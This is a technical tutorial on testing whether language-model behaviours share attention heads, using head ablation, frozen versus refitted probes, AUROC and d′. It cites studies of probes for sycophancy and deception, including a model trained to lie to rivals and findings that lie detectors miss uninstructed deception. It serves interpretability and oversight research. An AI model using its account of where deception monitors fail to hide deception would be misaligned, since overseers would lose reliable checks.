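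*Translation Heads* (2026) reports a similar separation between two sets of heads in Gemma-3-12B. When the researchers ablated 1% of the heads, chosen for their association with the target language, the model mixed English and other languages into its French translations. When they ablated 1% chosen for carrying meaning, the model wrote consistently in French but left out parts of the source. Both studies measured the models' output rather than probe AUROC.

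In the general-damage case, the four cells for A and B are the same as in the original example, and only the control result differs. Zeroing S_A lowers the control AUROC to 0.856, so the heads probably do something that many tasks depend on.

Random heads are a weaker check against this possibility, as *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) illustrates. Ablating the heads most important for translation reduced translation quality about twice as much as ablating random heads from the same layers. It also did more than random ablation to weaken the models' ability to tell right from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The paper suggests that the translation heads may reuse machinery from general language modelling. Its results correspond to one row of the table, with model performance in place of AUROC. Without a task that the ablation leaves intact, it is hard to tell whether translation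 and question answering share something specific or both rely on something that nearly every language task uses.

### Why equal falls in AUROC are not equal losses

How much separation a probe near an AUROC of 1 can lose unnoticed is easiest to see with d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average scores of the two classes divided by the standard deviation within each class. For normally distributed scores with the same spread in both classes, the earlier formula for AUROC becomes

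AUROC = Φ(d′/√2) and d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two random scores, and their difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) gives a short proof that also covers classes with different standard deviations.

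| d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.921 |
| 1 | 0.760 |
| 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose an ablation halves the separation of two probes, reducing d′ from 4 to 2 for probe A and from 2 to 1 for probe B. A's AUROC falls by less than 0.08 and B's by 0.16, so an experimenter who looked only at AUROC would conclude that B depended on the ablated heads twice as much as A did.

The effect is even stronger near the ceiling. If the scores are normally distributed and the classes are the same size, the 99.6% accuracy of Genadi and colleagues' best probe corresponds to a d′ of about 5.3 and an AUROC above 0.9999. An ablation that halved d′ would still leave an AUROC of 0.97.

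Converting the invented example to d′ changes one of its comparisons.

| Heads zeroed | d′ of probe A | d′ of probe B | d′ of control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| S_A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| S_B | 1.5 | 0.8 | – |
| Random | 2.8 | 2.3 | – |

Probe B's AUROC fell by 0.159 under S_A, while probe A's fell by 0.127 under S_B. In d′, however, probe A lost more than probe B, 1.5 against 1.3. Each probe lost almost the same share of its original separation, 50% for A and 52% for B, so the apparent asymmetry in AUROC came mostly from A's higher starting point. The control's AUROC fall of 0.011 also looks less negligible as a d′ loss of 0.3, or 10% of its separation, but this is still far below the losses of A and B.

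Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, argues that equal differences in AUROC represent equal amounts because AUROC is a probability. Correcting one wrongly ordered pair raises it by 1/(n⁺n⁻), where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of positive and negative examples, wherever the pair lies in the ranking. With 100 prompts in each class, that is 0.0001. This is true of pairs, but when AUROC is near 1, the classes can move much closer together before many pairs change order. d′ is therefore usually better for measuring how much of a signal an ablation removed, while AUROC remains the right measure of how well the probe ranks prompts.

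The conversion fails when every positive outranks every negative in the sample, because the AUROC is then exactly 1 and the formula gives an infinite d′. Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out data from the same distribution. In such cases, the experimenter can calculate d′ directly from the average scores and their standard deviations.

The other limit is that ablation may change the spread of the scores instead of the distance between the classes. If the negative scores have a standard deviation of 1, the positive scores have a standard deviation of σ, and the means are μ apart, the AUROC is Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), as *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* explains. With μ at 2, increasing σ from 1 to 2 lowers the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.814, though neither mean has changed. An experimenter who reports the means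 and standard deviations along with the AUROC can distinguish this change in spread from a loss of signal.

A harder contrast, such as one with less familiar questions, can lower the AUROC before ablation from the ceiling. That AUROC should still be well above chance (0.5), since a probe that starts at 0.6 can lose only 0.1 before it reaches chance.

### When the AUROC falls below 0.5

If the AUROC falls below 0.5 after ablation, the frozen probe still separates the classes to some extent, but now ranks them in the opposite order.

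The AUROC can fall below 0.5 when components contribute to the score in opposite directions. Suppose the heads in S_A push the two classes apart by 2.6 standard deviations along the probe's direction, while everything else pushes them 0.6 the other way. The intact d′ is 2.0 and the AUROC is 0.921. If zeroing S_A changes nothing else, d′ becomes −0.6 and the AUROC becomes 0.336. This drop is larger than a fall to 0.5, but the probe retains more information than it would at 0.5. The part of the drop below 0.5 is therefore not an additional loss of information, and a value only slightly below 0.5 may be due to chance.

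Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found that a probe's ranking could reverse almost completely without any ablation. In the game studied, a model had to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma-2-9B that always deceived rivals, then trained a probe for the bit using only conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC at the final layer was 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations.

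With allies, the true bit always matches the answer the model is expected to give, so the first probe could have learned either. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the expected answer ranks the true bit backwards. A reversed AUROC after an ablation could likewise mean that the probe had been tracking something other than what its label suggested.

### What the labels mark

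Pandey's sycophancy contrast labels prompts as positive when the user is wrong, regardless of how the model responds. A probe trained on these labels therefore detects a property of the prompt rather than sycophancy. If the truth contrast also takes its labels from the prompts, a joint drop points to heads that help represent wrong claims in two settings, but those heads don't necessarily make the model agree with the user.

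Jayabahu gives a formula for how often a label based on the prompt matches what the model did. If half the prompts instruct the model to be honest and half to deceive, the label "instructed to deceive" agrees with "the model lied" on a share of the prompts equal to

½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. The same reasoning applies to sycophancy. A model cannot give in to a false belief when the user is right, so the first rate is zero. Pandey's Gemma-2-2B agreed with 28% of users' wrong beliefs, which gives ½(1 + 0.28), or 0.64. The label "the user is wrong" therefore differs from "the model was sycophantic" on more than a third of the prompts.

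Probes trained on instructions to deceive can fail to detect other kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* uses training data that pairs the same factual statement with an honest or a dishonest system prompt. The researchers insert the statement as the model's reply, so the probe learns to predict the instruction from text that the model did not generate. Bajwa and Poesio trained deception probes on similar data. Their best AUROC was 0.992 on another dataset in which only the system prompt differed, but 0.706 on one in which the replies themselves were honest or deceptive.

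*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in responses the models generated themselves. Its detectors separated truthful responses from instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, and from uninstructed deception with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.72.

The experimenter labels prompts by behaviour by running the intact model and sorting them according to its responses. Genadi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B 817 factual questions and challenged each answer with a phrase such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The model abandoned a correct answer in 21% of cases and kept it in 31%, giving groups of roughly 170 and 250 questions. The user expresses doubt in both groups, and only the model's response differs. The equivalent with Pandey's prompts would be to keep only those with wrong beliefs and compare the ones where the model agrees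 with the ones where it disagrees. For truth judgement, the label would be the model's answer, "true" or "false".

Labelling by behaviour requires a model that often agrees with wrong beliefs and often disagrees with them. In Pandey's held-out set, Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong belief, so it would provide no negative examples. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with only 3.5%, so 200 prompts would yield about seven positives, and moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by 0.14. The label may also track difficulty, if the model agrees more often on questions where its answers are less certain. Starting from questions the model answers correctly, as Genadi and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but some of those answers may still be guesses.

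Ablation can also change the behaviour that defines the labels. When Pandey zeroed the heads that ranked highly for both behaviours in Gemma-2-2B, agreement with wrong beliefs rose from 28% to 81%. Relabelling the prompts after the ablation would change at least 53% of the labels, so a change in AUROC could come from the new labels as well as the new activations. If the experimenter keeps the original labels, the AUROC measures how well the ablated model's activations still predict what the intact model did.

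## What zeroing a head removes from the model

Zeroing an attention head changes a probe's score in two ways. It directly removes the vector that the head wrote, and it indirectly changes what later components compute. For a frozen probe, one trained on the intact model and applied unchanged after ablation, the two effects add up exactly:

z − z′ = w·a + Σ w·(c − c′)

Here z and z′ are a prompt's scores before and after the ablation, and a is the vector the head wrote at the token position the probe reads. The sum runs over every head and MLP between the ablated head and the probe, where c and c′ are each component's outputs at that position before and after the ablation.

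An experimenter can calculate the direct effect without ablating anything, by subtracting w·a from each prompt's score on the intact model and recomputing the AUROC. Any difference between this AUROC and the one after a real ablation comes from later components. If the subtraction gives 0.80 and the real ablation gives 0.95, later components restored most of the separation between the classes. If the real ablation gives 0.65, their contribution to the separation also depended on the head.

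Some heads have no direct effect on the probe. If a head writes only at the word "Sydney" and the probe reads the last token of the prompt, zeroing the head can affect the probe only through later heads that copy information forward.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

*Thinking Sparks!* splits a head's output into an average and a deviation:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts and δ(x) is what is particular to prompt x. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces a(x) with μ, so it removes only δ(x). A third method, resampling ablation, replaces a(x) with the head's output on another prompt x′, which is μ + δ(x′).

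On the direct path, zero and mean ablation give the same AUROC. Let r(x) be the part of the score that does not come from the head. Replacing the head's output with a constant vector k, which is zero for zero ablation and μ for mean ablation, makes the score r(x) + w·k. The term w·k is the same for every prompt, so it does not affect the ranking or the AUROC.

This constructed example compares the methods when only the direct path matters. Let x be +1 for positive prompts and −1 for negative ones. The head contributes 3 + x to the score, and everything else contributes x plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The probe has learned a bias of −3, which cancels the head's constant 3, so it classifies prompts with a cut-off at zero.

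| Replacement for the head's output | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| Zeros | 0.921 | 0.51 |
| Its average output | 0.921 | 0.84 |
| Its output on a random prompt | 0.835 | 0.74 |
| Its output on a prompt of the opposite class | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Zeroing lowers the probe's scores by 4 on positive prompts and by 2 on negative prompts, so the probe labels almost every prompt negative and its accuracy falls to near chance. The AUROC is the same as under mean ablation. Resampling lowers the AUROC further because half of the replacement outputs come from the opposite class. If all of them do, they cancel the signal from the other components entirely. Resampling can therefore lower the AUROC by more than the loss of the head's own information would.

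The equality between zero and mean ablation holds only if every prompt uses the same μ. *Thinking Sparks!* defines a separate average for each token position, so if prompts vary in length, their last tokens are at different positions and get different averages. Counting positions from the end of the prompt avoids this. Averaging the positive and negative prompts separately would be worse, because the replacement would contain the label.

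### Normalisation after attention

In many models, including Llama, heads write to the residual stream without normalisation, so the derivation holds exactly for a probe that reads the stream directly. Before adding the sum of a layer's head outputs to the stream, Google's Gemma 2 models divide it by its root-mean-square size and multiply each dimension by a fixed weight. Removing one head changes the size of the sum, which rescales the contributions of all the other heads in the layer. This rescaling varies from prompt to prompt, so zero and mean ablation no longer differ by a constant.

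Removing a head's average output can change the ranking even if that output has no component along the probe's direction, because it changes the length by which the heads' summed output is divided. Suppose the other heads in the layer sum to a vector of length 2 on a positive prompt, with a component of 1.2 along the probe's direction. On a negative prompt, the length is 1 and the component is 0.8. The rest of the stream contributes equally to both scores, and the fixed weights are all 1. After zero ablation, dividing by length gives 0.6 for the positive prompt and 0.8 for the negative one, so the two are ranked in the wrong order. If mean ablation instead inserts a vector of length 2 at right angles to everything else, the lengths become √8 and √5 and the contributions become 0.42 and 0.36, which correctly ranks the positive prompt higher.

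The normalisation can also hide a head's importance. If two heads in a layer write the same vector and the others write nothing, zeroing one halves the sum and the normalisation doubles it back, so the stream does not change. Gemma-2-2B has only eight heads per layer, so one head can contribute much of the sum. For these models, the direct effect has to include the rescaling, which an experimenter can calculate from the stored outputs of all the layer's heads.

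### When zero and mean ablation disagree

In models without this extra normalisation, any difference between the two AUROCs must come through later heads and MLPs. Wang (2026) argues in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that later components are calibrated to a head's average output, so removing that output causes damage that makes the head look more important than it is.

Zeroing a head and mean-ablating it can give very different results. In one experiment on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, zeroing a head lowered the activation of a feature associated with repeated text by 57%, while mean ablation raised it by 7%. Part of this gap may be a direct effect of zeroing, which removes the head's average contribution to the feature, while mean ablation keeps it. Adding the same constant to every example changes the feature's activation but not AUROC, so the gap might have been much smaller if the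 experiment had measured AUROC for telling repeated text from other text.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared zero and mean ablation in Gemma-2-9B while a system prompt gave the model one of three sycophantic personas (warm, flattering or conflict-avoiding). They measured how far each ablation moved the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities do not change. For one head in layer 22, the divergence was 8 to 11 times as large under zero ablation as under mean ablation. They interpret a high ratio as a sign that the head's average output cannot substitute for the head. However, a small effect under mean ablation suggests that the average substitutes well and that the model mostly needed the constant part of that output.

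*Thinking Sparks!* nevertheless used zero ablation, because its mathematics problems varied too much to provide a good reference set. In a pilot on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, mean-ablating either of two sets of five heads lowered the score on a mathematics benchmark from about 60 to about 50, so mean ablation barely distinguished the two sets. But zeroing also had problems. Zeroing a set of heads associated with trivia questions reduced the same model's scores to zero on all four benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in science. In the version with 7 billion parameters, zeroing the corresponding set lowered the mathematics score only from 81.9 to 79.5. The paper treats a large fall as evidence only that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

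The constant part, μ, is irrelevant to a test of shared information because it is the same for every prompt and so cannot carry information about whether a claim is wrong. If zeroing a set of heads lowers both probes' AUROCs and mean ablation lowers neither, the joint drop is probably because later components no longer receive the constant input they normally get. A joint drop under both methods is better evidence that the heads' variation from prompt to prompt matters to both probes.

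### Redundancy and compensation

An ablation can also have too small an effect. If several components carry the same information (redundancy), removing some of them changes little. A later component may also change its output in response to the ablation and make up for some of the loss (compensation). In 2023, McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect, after finding that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. The effect occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have trained the model to work with parts missing.

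Two constructed cases show how redundancy and compensation affect a frozen probe. In both, the intact probe has a d′ of 4. In the first case, two heads write the same signal and each contributes 2. In the second, head 1 contributes all 4. Head 2 is a backup that contributes nothing while head 1 is working and 3.2 when head 1 is missing.

| Heads zeroed | AUROC with duplicates | AUROC with a backup |
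|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Head 1 | 0.921 | 0.988 |
| Head 2 | 0.921 | 0.998 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the two heads are duplicates, zeroing both lowers the AUROC by 0.498, more than three times the sum of the drops from zeroing each alone, even though neither head responds to the loss of the other. This discrepancy arises only because AUROC changes slowly near 1. In d′, the separate losses are 2 and 2, which add up to the joint loss of 4. When one head is a backup for the other, the separate losses in d′ are 0.8 and 0, but the joint loss is 4. Measuring d′ therefore helps distinguish real compensation from the effect of the AUROC scale.

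Information about truth seems to be widely available across heads. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes on the output of every head just before the model answered, chose one head per layer and averaged the probes' predictions over all layers. Choosing the heads at random instead of taking the best one in each layer changed the AUROC by less than 0.007 in nine combinations of model and dataset. Averaging over many layers can make up for a weak head in any one layer, so the heads may still differ in how informative they are. The study also did not ablate any heads, so it shows that many heads contain the information but not that any of them could replace another.

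Joint ablation provides more direct evidence. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, zeroing four heads together lowered accuracy from 0.843 to 0.151, while zeroing them one at a time left it at 0.831, 0.807, 0.772 and 0.596. The "probe" in that paper is a retrieval task, not a linear classifier. The 51-million-parameter model reads a sentence giving a secret code and later has to repeat it. All four heads attend strongly to the place where the code first appeared, so they probably do similar work. Accuracy also has a ceiling, so the result does not distinguish duplicates from backups.

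The heads that the model relied on also varied between training runs. In the first model, zeroing all 32 heads in the last two layers lowered accuracy only from 0.843 to 0.826. A model with the same architecture but a different random seed reached an accuracy of 0.526. Zeroing four heads in its last two layers reduced this to 0.273, and zeroing the original four first-layer heads reduced it to 0.251. A set of heads found in one model may therefore be incomplete in another.

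### Heads in parallel and heads in series

Comparing joint and separate ablations can also indicate how heads are connected. Wang studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They rely on a previous-token head, which records at each position which token came before. Wang used the weights of GPT-2 small to sort its heads into groups that could easily pass information among themselves. One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads.

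To measure copying, Wang gave the model a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and recorded how much better it predicted the repeat than the first block. Wang then mean-ablated different parts of the group and calculated how much of this advantage disappeared.

| Heads mean-ablated | Number of heads | Copying advantage lost |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% |
| Other heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% |
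| Previous-token head and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% |
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% |

The previous-token head and the other 24 heads seem to work in parallel. Removing either has little effect, but removing both has a far larger effect than the 15.4% obtained by adding the two separate effects. One explanation is that each can supply what the induction heads need when the other is missing.

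The induction heads, by contrast, seem to be partly in series with the other 25. Removing the five alone causes a drop of 60.8%, but removing them after the other 25 causes a further drop of only 21.8 percentage points. Removing the other 25 may already have cut off most of the induction heads' input, leaving them less to contribute. A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects therefore suggests parallel routes, and a smaller one suggests a chain, though both patterns can occur within one group.

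Jain and colleagues found that zeroing six sycophancy-related heads together had only 17% to 24% of the summed effect of zeroing them separately, depending on the persona. With ten heads, the figure was 96% to 148%. They call the six heads redundant and say the heads compensate for each other. But if one head could replace another, zeroing both should change the output at least as much as zeroing one. Zeroing two heads in layer 22 together produced a divergence of 0.004, while the divergences from zeroing them separately added up to 0.019. At least one of the two must therefore have produced a divergence of 0.0095 or more on its own, so zeroing both changed the output less than zeroing just that one.

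Opposing effects would explain this better. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the model's predictions:

K(both) ≈ K(first) + K(second) + interaction

The interaction is positive if the two ablations push the predictions in the same direction and negative if they push in opposite directions. Two equal pushes in the same direction double the change in the predictions and quadruple the divergence, so the joint effect is twice the sum of the separate effects. Equal and opposite pushes cancel. Jain and colleagues describe as synergistic a pair of heads whose joint effect is 1.74 times the sum, but two ablations could produce that figure just by pushing the predictions in the same direction.

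KL divergence is hard to use for counting how many heads perform the same function because it grows roughly with the square of small effects. A loss in d′ keeps its sign, and losses from different heads add up when their effects are independent and the spread of the scores stays the same. Jain and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish the three personas but did not measure how ablation affected those probes, so their results do not show whether ablating the six heads would change the scores of a frozen sycophancy probe.

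### Why an unchanged AUROC does not show separation

If zeroing the heads most important for sycophancy leaves the truth probe's AUROC unchanged, the two behaviours may share no internal information, or the truth probe may be reading another copy of the same error signal. The experimenter ranked the heads using only sycophancy prompts, so the zeroed set could easily miss a head that carries a second copy on true-or-false prompts.

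Wang's results for other models show how misleading it can be to ablate only a few heads. Across six models, mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the copying advantage. The highest figure, for GPT-Neo, is weak evidence about induction heads, because ablating random sets of 32 heads in that model removed 63.5% or more. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the five heads removed only 4.7%, but ablating the whole group of 47 heads that contains them removed 93.4%, compared with 2.0% for random sets of the same size.

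The layer at which the experimenter reads the model also matters. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how models distinguish meanings of the same word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well the distance between a model's two representations of the word predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. They zeroed the weights that determine where the heads attend, rather than the heads' outputs, so the heads still wrote something to the stream.

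Rivière and Trott disabled two heads in a model with 14 million parameters, which made its representations clearly worse. One head mattered more early in training and the other later, while disabling both did harm more consistently throughout. In a model with 410 million parameters, intervening on six candidate heads had an effect about 30 times smaller. This effect was concentrated in the first 12 of 24 layers, and in the last layers it was no larger than the effect of disabling control heads. A probe on an early layer of such a model might therefore show a drop in performance that a probe on a late layer misses. Rivière and Trott fitted a new regression for each layer and ablation, so their measure is closer to a refitted probe than to a frozen one.

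Ablating progressively more heads can reveal a dependence that ablating only a few may not. The table extends the invented example from the worked test, in which A is sycophancy, B is truth judgement and the experimenter zeroes the heads ranked highest for A.

| Heads zeroed | d′ of probe A | d′ of probe B | d′ of control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
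| 20 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

Zeroing the first ten of A's heads lowers B's AUROC by only 0.006, less than the 0.013 drop from zeroing 20 random heads in the original example. Zeroing the next ten halves B's d′, while the control loses little. An experimenter who stopped after the first ten would conclude that B did not depend on A's heads.

Ranking the heads only once, on the intact model, can still miss backup heads. In the earlier example, zeroing head 2 alone changed nothing, so a ranking by separate ablations would put it at the bottom. Its effect appears only after head 1 is zeroed. Zeroing the most important head, ranking the remaining heads again on the ablated model, and repeating solves this problem. Each round requires a new run for every remaining head, but adding several heads to the ablated set per round reduces the total number of runs.

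The number of heads that can usefully be zeroed is limited, because removing enough heads damages every behaviour. In GPT-2 Large, the group containing most of the main induction heads had 184 heads, a quarter of the model's total, and zeroing random sets of that size removed 20% to 24% of the copying advantage. A fall in B's d′ is informative only if the control probe is largely unaffected and zeroing matched random sets has little effect.

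If ablating A's heads reduces probe A to chance but leaves probe B unchanged, behaviour B probably does not need those heads. The two behaviours could still use the same information if different heads write it on the two kinds of prompt. Ablating A's heads alone cannot rule this out, but probe transfer can test for it.

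## Whether the information is gone and whether the model used it

Zeroing the heads that matter for sycophancy can lower the AUROC of a frozen truth probe even if the residual stream still contains information about whether a claim is wrong. Refitting the probe on the ablated model's activations tests whether a different linear probe can find that information. Neither probe can show whether the model used the information to produce its answers. Testing that requires measuring the answers.

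### Frozen and refitted probes

To refit a probe, the experimenter zeroes the heads, runs the training prompts again and trains a new logistic regression on the resulting activations, using the same labels, layer and token position as before. The experimenter then scores the frozen and refitted probes on the same held-out prompts, with the heads still zeroed.

The refitted probe needs its own regularisation strength, because ablation can shrink the activations. If every activation halves, the weights have to double to produce the same scores, which quadruples a penalty on their squared length. Keeping the old strength could make the refitted probe look worse than it should.

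*Refit the Probe* shows with a two-number example how the frozen and refitted probes can disagree. Suppose the stream contains a label y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the frozen probe reads only the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y). The frozen probe now gives every prompt the same score, but a refitted probe reads the second copy and separates the classes as well as before. The model's answers go wrong if its later layers read the first copy, even though the information is still there, but do not change if those layers read the second.

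With two identical copies, a regularised probe would split its weight evenly between them, and removing its direction would delete both. This fails when one copy is noisier than the other. Let y be +1 or −1, and add independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the first copy and 1 to the second. The best linear probe weights each copy by the inverse of its noise variance, so its direction is (4, 1), while the difference between the class means has direction (1, 1).

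| Direction removed | AUROC of frozen probe | AUROC of refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| The probe's own direction, (4, 1) | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| The difference between class means, (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The frozen probe falls to chance in both cases, but only the refitted probe shows that most of the ability to rank the prompts remains after removing (4, 1).

*Refit the Probe* ran this check on small four-layer models, including transformers, trained on three tasks: tracking whether a string contained an odd number of ones so far (parity), the combined effect of a series of permutations, and how deeply brackets were nested. Removing the probe's direction and refitting did not lower accuracy, which stayed at 1.000 for bracket depth in a transformer's first layer and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for parity in the last layer of a Mamba model, an architecture without attention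 heads. Across 60 trained models, 58 refitted probes came within 0.02 of the original's accuracy.

### Removing every linear trace

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, a method for removing information that a single direction does not fully capture. The experimenter trains a linear classifier, removes the direction it uses, trains another on what is left, and repeats this until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

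*Refit the Probe* applied this method to two pretrained models that it had fine-tuned to compute parity: Pythia-160M, which is a transformer, and Mamba-130M. It measured the damage as

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

so a loss of 1 means that the model is reduced to guessing.

| Removed from one layer | Relative loss, Pythia-160M | Relative loss, Mamba-130M |
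|---|---|---|
| The probe's direction | 0.036 | 0.0002 |
| All directions found by iterative projection | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Random directions | 0.024 | 0.013 |

Both models lost most of their ability to do the task after the more thorough removal, but an experimenter who removed only the probe's direction would conclude that neither model needed the information.

The removal was still incomplete. After up to 256 of the 768 directions were removed, new probes reached an accuracy of 0.54 in Pythia and 0.64 in Mamba, where chance is 0.5. Across parity and bracket depth, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. The results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. On bracket depth, removing random directions lowered Pythia's score by 0.42, so its drop of 0.92 after the targeted removal is weaker evidence. The random control also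 cannot rule out that the directions found by iterative projection carried other information the task needs.

For a linear probe, removing so many directions is usually unnecessary. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because, for a convex loss such as the one that logistic regression minimises, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's mean. If the means are equal, the probe therefore can't do better than if every prompt had the same activation.

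With two classes, removing the difference between their means is enough. This is why removing (1, 1) in the example made the refitted probe fail, while removing (4, 1) did not. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this approach on gender information in word embeddings (vectors that represent words). A single projection based on class means hid the information from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection, and changed the similarities between other words less.

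LEACE is also the name of a removal method that changes the activations as little as possible on average. It rescales them to have equal variance in every direction, removes the difference between the class means, and then reverses the rescaling.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that after LEACE, a logistic probe refitted on the same data has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction. This doesn't show whether the removal works on other data, so the experimenter needs to test it on new prompts.

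### From directions to heads

Zeroing a head, unlike these methods, leaves every direction open to the other components. The theorem about class means still applies, because it does not depend on how the activations arose. Since the residual stream is a sum, the difference between the class means at the probe's layer and position is also a sum:

Δ = Δe + Σ Δa(k, j) + Σ Δm(k)

Each term is the difference between a component's average outputs on positive and negative prompts. The embedding term Δe is zero if every prompt ends with the same token. After an ablation, a refitted probe can still detect a difference between the two sets of prompts unless the remaining terms add up to zero in every dimension.

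Zeroing heads is more likely to lower the refitted probe's AUROC partway than to bring it to 0.5. Zeroing 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B leaves 193 others active, and any of them could produce slightly different outputs for right and wrong claims. The refitted probe may still miss a small difference if it has few training prompts or the activations are noisy.

The main warning in *Refit the Probe*, that a fall in a frozen probe's score does not show that the information has gone, also applies to head ablation. Checking whether it has gone requires only one more probe for each behaviour and set of heads. The paper's figures do not apply to head ablation, because a head can write along many directions at once and zeroing it removes them all.

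The paper also shows why redundancy among heads differs from redundancy among directions. In its transformers trained on bracket depth, all four heads in the first layer attended to the text almost identically, and the paper infers that no single head was necessary. But removing 32 directions from the stream after that layer caused a relative loss of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions. Several heads can write the same information along the same few directions, so if zeroing one head leaves both probes intact, projection ablation may still reveal that both behaviours depend on what that head writes.

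### Reading the two AUROCs together

In the worked test's invented example, zeroing the sycophancy heads lowered the frozen truth probe's AUROC from 0.961 to 0.802. When a refitted probe is added, the results fall into three main patterns.

| Pattern | Frozen AUROC | Refitted AUROC | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the frozen probe falls | 0.802 | 0.955 | The information is still linearly readable, but along another direction |
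| Both fall | 0.802 | 0.810 | Much of the linearly readable information is gone |
| Neither falls | 0.950 | 0.955 | Neither the probe nor the information depends much on these heads |

If ablation lowers the accuracy of the frozen probes for both behaviours but not that of the refitted probes, the two frozen probes relied on the same heads, but the model may have another source of the information for either behaviour. If the refitted probes also lose accuracy, nothing else at that layer and position fully replaces what the heads supplied. Even then, the behaviours may not share a variable, because one head can write unrelated information for each.

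Often both probes' scores fall, but the frozen probe's score falls further. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found this pattern during training, without ablating anything. During reinforcement learning on coding problems, the score of a probe frozen on the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell about half as far, to 0.792. According to the paper, this comparison does not separate a rotation of the model's representation from a loss of information.

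A refitted probe should rarely do much worse than a frozen one on prompts like those it was trained on, because refitting could have produced the frozen weights. It can do far worse on other kinds of prompts. Jayabahu compared the two in the secret-bit game, again training the probes on conversations with allies and testing them on conversations with rivals.

Fourteen system prompts told Llama-3.1-8B how to treat rivals. Probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. This wide range doesn't necessarily mean that some prompts changed how the model represented the truth, because a single probe, fitted on another system prompt and then frozen, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. In the most extreme case, both probes classified held-out ally conversations perfectly, but on rival conversations the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. The truth was clearly still readable,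 so the refitted probe must have learned to track something else.

Frozen probes can also mislead. Jayabahu took a probe trained on a version of the game that stated the bit and applied it, without refitting, to a version where the model had to infer the bit. The probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both kinds of probe. In an ablation experiment, also testing both on the other behaviour's contrast could show whether refitting changed what the probe tracks.

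### What a probe at chance can miss

Even if a refitted linear probe falls to 0.5, the information may remain in a nonlinear form. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds of iterative projection to remove gender information from word embeddings. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. A language model's MLPs are also nonlinear, so later layers might be able to use information that a linear probe cannot detect.

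One of the small Mamba models in *Refit the Probe* may have done this. Removing 23 directions lowered the accuracy of new probes for parity to 0.514, but the model solved the task as well as before. This happened in only one training run, and the paper does not identify what the model used instead.

A single probe can also miss information whose direction varies between groups of prompts. Suppose wrong claims raise one coordinate of the stream by 1 on geography questions and lower it by 1 on history questions, with equal numbers of each. The class means are then equal, so one linear probe fails, but a separate probe for each subject could succeed. In embeddings of chest X-rays, He and colleagues found a related problem. After they used LEACE to remove information about whether a patient had a chest tube, that information was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Computing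 the AUROC separately for each subject and prompt template helps detect such cases only if the experimenter also trains a probe within each group.

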